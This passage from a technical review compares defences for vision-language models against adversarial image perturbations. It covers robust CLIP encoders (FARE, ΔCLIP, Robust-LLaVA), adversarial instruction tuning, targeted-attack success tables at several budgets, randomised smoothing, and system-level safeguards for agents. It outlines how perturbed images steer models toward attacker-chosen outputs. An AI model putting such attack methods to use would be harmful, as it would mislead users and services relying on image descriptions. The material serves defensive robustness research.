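FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues presented in *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels. It compares the new encoder's features for the perturbed picture with the original encoder's features $f_0$ for the clean one:

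$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The permitted perturbations include $\delta=0$, so the features of unaltered images also stay close to those from the original encoder. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest of the model.

Staying close to the original features also limits how robust the encoder can become. Suppose two pictures differ by at most 8 levels at every pixel, perhaps because one contains a word in faint lettering. The picture halfway between them is within 4 levels of both. At a budget of 4, FARE trains the encoder to give this halfway picture the original features of both pictures. If those two sets of features are a distance $d$ apart, the halfway picture's new features must be at least $d/2$ away from one of them.

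### Starting from a robust encoder

Later work gave up compatibility with existing VLMs. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) took two large encoders, ViT-H and ViT-G, that other researchers had trained adversarially on web-scale image-text pairs and then on ImageNet. They then trained LLaVA's connector and language model around each encoder, using the ordinary recipe and no adversarial images.

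To choose the encoders, they learned a linear map from each candidate's features to CLIP's and attacked the result with a budget of 1. The two large encoders kept much of their robustness, while smaller ones adversarially trained only on ImageNet lost more.

Wang, Xie and colleagues trained an encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch on DataComp-1B, a collection of image-text pairs from the internet. To save computation, they began with small images and weak attacks.

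| Stage | Picture width (pixels) | PGD steps | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8 | 128 million |

This schedule takes about a ninth of the computation needed to use the third stage's settings for every sample, measured by the number of image squares processed in all passes. It still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU v4 processors.

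The second stage was adversarial instruction tuning, in which PGD perturbs each training image to make the VLM answer the instruction incorrectly. It took only about a day and a half on 32 GPUs.

Malik, Naseer and Khan combined the two approaches in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026). They used an existing robust encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, which has the same ViT-L/14 design as standard CLIP and had no further training on ImageNet. They applied adversarial instruction tuning to the connector and language model.

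### What robustness costs

The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of COCO images. All three studies let the attacker use the victim's weights and ran a series of untargeted attacks based on Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Study | Version of LLaVA | Unaltered images | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Standard CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
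| | TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 |
| | FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 |
| | ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 |
| | ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 8 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 |
| Malik, Shamshad and colleagues | Standard CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| | FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| | Robust ViT-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 |
| Malik, Naseer and Khan | Standard CLIP | 121.3 | – | 1.6 |
| | FARE | 108.7 | – | 17.9 |
| | AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | – | 53.1 |
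| | AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning at 4 | 112.8 | – | 56.2 |

FARE's score at a budget of 8 ranges from 17.9 to 30.4 across studies, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. But within each study, the encoder with large-scale adversarial training scores 2.5 to 3 times as high as FARE. The 2026 comparison is the fairest, because both encoders have the same design and Malik, Naseer and Khan retrained FARE for larger pictures to match. ΔCLIP and the robust ViT-G, by contrast, are much larger than the encoder FARE uses.

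They conclude that adversarial training on image-text pairs matters more than scale alone. AdvXLCLIP-L supports this, since it beat the larger ViT-H and ViT-G encoders, which had extra training on ImageNet. Their other evidence is weaker. The ImageNet-only encoder in their VLM tests, ViT-B/16, did worse than FARE under the strongest attack, but it was also the smallest encoder.

The formula used above for filters gives the share of images that must be attacked before a defence starts to raise average performance. With the 2026 scores at a budget of 8, that share on the captioning test is about 44% for FARE and 2% for AdvXLCLIP-L. For AdvXLCLIP-L, it rises to 8% on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, and 19% on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the picture. These shares leave out the cost of training.

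Robust encoders lose the most accuracy at reading text in images. On unaltered TextVQA images, accuracy is 42.9% with standard CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE. The halfway-picture argument suggests that some loss of faint detail is unavoidable, but most of FARE's loss probably has another cause. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, ΔCLIP scored only one point below standard CLIP, 45.1% against 46.1%. The cause may be FARE's retraining on ImageNet, which has short category labels instead of captions.

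### Training with instructions

The InstructTA paper (Wang et al.) suggests two defences but tests neither. The first is adversarial training, during fine-tuning or pre-training, on images computed for particular instructions. Adversarial instruction tuning comes close to this, because each perturbation depends on the instruction and its correct answer.

The method fails on a standard encoder. When Malik, Naseer and Khan applied it to LLaVA with standard CLIP, the average caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack stayed near zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that the same experiment produced a "completely crashed model". The instructions therefore can't replace a robust encoder.

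Adversarial instruction tuning helps a model that has a robust encoder, but less than the encoder itself does. Under attack at a budget of 8, replacing FARE with ΔCLIP raised accuracy on VQAv2 from 20.7% to 41.1%, and adding the tuning raised it to 52.4%. On captions, nearly all the improvement came from the encoder. The tuning added only 4.9 points to the caption score under attack and lowered it by 11.5 points on unaltered images, which is a poor trade.

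During this stage, Wang, Xie and colleagues kept training the encoder at a twentieth of the usual learning rate. Malik, Naseer and Khan got better results by freezing it. Updating it lowered the average caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, a drop they attribute to the loss of robust features the encoder had already learned.

Neither experiment fully tests InstructTA's proposal. LLaVA's connector doesn't read the instruction, so there are no instruction-aware features to protect. The attacks used in training were also untargeted. A direct test would be to train a model like InstructBLIP on InstructTA's adversarial images, then attack it with new target texts and new kinds of questions.

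### From a budget of 8 to a budget of 16

Most of the recent attacks on commercial models use a budget of 16, while adversarial training usually uses 4 or 8. A model that resists every perturbation at 8 can still fail at 16. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this using targeted attacks with full access to the model. They tried to make it output six exact sentences, each on ten images.

| Version of LLaVA | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
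|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| FARE | 0% | 1.7% | 65.0% |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 4 | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 8 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |

FARE appears almost perfectly safe at an attack budget of 8 but fails most of the time at 16. The training budget also matters, since tuning at 8 instead of 4 lowered the attack success rate at 16 from 20.0% (12 of 60) to 3.3% (2 of 60). Without adversarial instruction tuning, ΔCLIP still produced one of the six sentences in 90% of attempts at 16.

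TeCoA had a lower rate than FARE but isn't necessarily the better defence. Its captions had an average CIDEr score of 65.2 under attack at a budget of 4, compared with 80.4 for FARE. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that TeCoA's answers depend less on the image, which would make them harder to control but also less useful.

The FARE result at 8 is uncertain. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues found that attacks with twice as many steps succeeded 12% of the time, and that none of 75 attempts succeeded against the robust ViT-G. In 2026, Malik, Naseer and Khan described targeted attacks on FARE at 8 as largely successful, while their own models suppressed them. Their version of FARE took images of 336 by 336 pixels, which give the attacker more than twice as many values to change as images of 224 by 224.

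All these attackers could compute gradients through the victim, which attackers on commercial models can't do. In that respect, 3.3% overstates the risk from a transferred image. But making a model write an exact sentence is much harder than making it roughly describe another scene, and the test could miss attacks that achieve only the easier goal. For two of the six target sentences, the most robust model never wrote the attacker's words at a budget of 16, yet its caption scores fell to 42 and 52, from above 100 at a budget of 8. A useful next step would be to test images from O-Attack or IAU-FOA on these models, with the caption comparison used in the commercial tests.

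At a budget of 16, some successful attacks may also be visible as text. Wang, Xie and colleagues noticed that images computed against their robust models seemed to contain written parts of the target sentence. A VLM needs to read faint text in ordinary pictures, so training it to ignore every change within this budget would remove a useful ability. The researchers suggest adding pictures with misleading text to the training data so the model could learn how to treat such text.

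### What a certificate guarantees

The scores above were measured against particular attacks, and a stronger attack can lower them. In the 2026 tests at a budget of 8, FARE scored 48.6 on COCO captions against a single Auto-PGD attack and 17.9 against the full series. Certified robustness, by contrast, is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer.

Randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved such a guarantee in 2019, runs a classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has a probability of at least $q$, above one half, the answer can't change for any perturbation with

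$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A moderation service could apply this to a VLM by asking whether a picture shows violence and accepting only "yes" or "no".

Suppose all 1,000 noisy copies get the answer "yes". This establishes a $q$ of about 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.993)$ is about 2.46. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and very strong noise of $\sigma=0.5$, the guarantee covers perturbations up to a length of 1.23. But a perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a picture by 8 levels has a length of

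$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2$$

If every pixel may change, the guarantee therefore covers changes of only about 0.8 of a level per pixel. Covering a budget of 8 levels with the same number of copies would require noise with a standard deviation nearly five times the full pixel range, which would obscure almost all of the photograph.

Free-form descriptions pose a further problem, because 1,000 noisy copies of an image may produce 1,000 different captions. The service would need a fixed rule for grouping captions with the same meaning before it could count votes. Even then, the guarantee would only be that the winning group is stable, and that group might still describe the image wrongly.

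Malik, Naseer and Khan also add noise to incoming images, but without a guarantee. The noise made LLaVA with standard CLIP roughly as robust as the specially trained models, even when the attacker averaged over noisy copies. They say it doesn't protect against attackers with full knowledge of the defence.

### Checking features across questions

InstructTA's second proposed defence is a detector that checks for inconsistencies between the instruction-aware features of clean and adversarial images. A service normally receives only one version of an image, so it has no clean copy for comparison. It could instead ask several questions about the same image and measure how much the features change.

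InstructTA draws its instructions independently, which favors features that stay the same whatever the question. This gives some reason to expect that a detector could flag adversarial images by checking whether their features vary with the question.

The attacker could easily remove this signal by using the same instruction for both pictures at each step. The loss would then be lowest for an image whose features vary with the instruction exactly as the target picture's do. The signal may be weak anyway, because the paraphrases are so similar. The check also can't work on LLaVA and similar models, which have no instruction-aware features.

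### Measures around the model

Keeping the encoder and instructions secret helps a provider less than the InstructTA setting suggests. O-Attack and IAU-FOA succeed on most images without knowing the encoder, and InstructTA already assumes that the instructions are secret.

Checking the answer with a second model is more promising if the two models have different weaknesses. The best attacks often mislead several commercial models with the same image, so a second model with an ordinary encoder may make the same error. A model with an adversarially trained encoder would be a better choice. Even if it is worse at reading small text, it could still recognize a dog on a beach in an image that the first model described as a table of pastries.

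The two models should answer separately. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues built a version of LLaVA that combined the features of a robust encoder with those of standard CLIP. Its captions of unaltered images improved, but under a single Auto-PGD attack at a budget of 4 it scored 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone, because the attacker only had to exploit the weaker encoder. If the models answer separately, the system can send a picture to a person for review when they disagree.

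For agents, the provider can also limit the harm a misleading image can cause. An agent could describe products without approval but need the user's approval before it pays, sends a message or runs a program. The approval request should show the item and price from the shop's records, because a summary by the misled model could repeat the attacker's claim. These limits work even if the perturbation goes undetected, but they can't protect a user who acts on a false description.

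The strongest of these tests need the model's weights, so outsiders can't run them on a closed model. Its developers could run them and publish the results in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Success rates at budgets of 4, 8 and 16 would be most useful alongside accuracy on unaltered images, with separate rates for producing an exact sentence and for changing the meaning of the response. A single figure at a budget of 4 would make FARE and the most robust version of ΔCLIP look equally safe.
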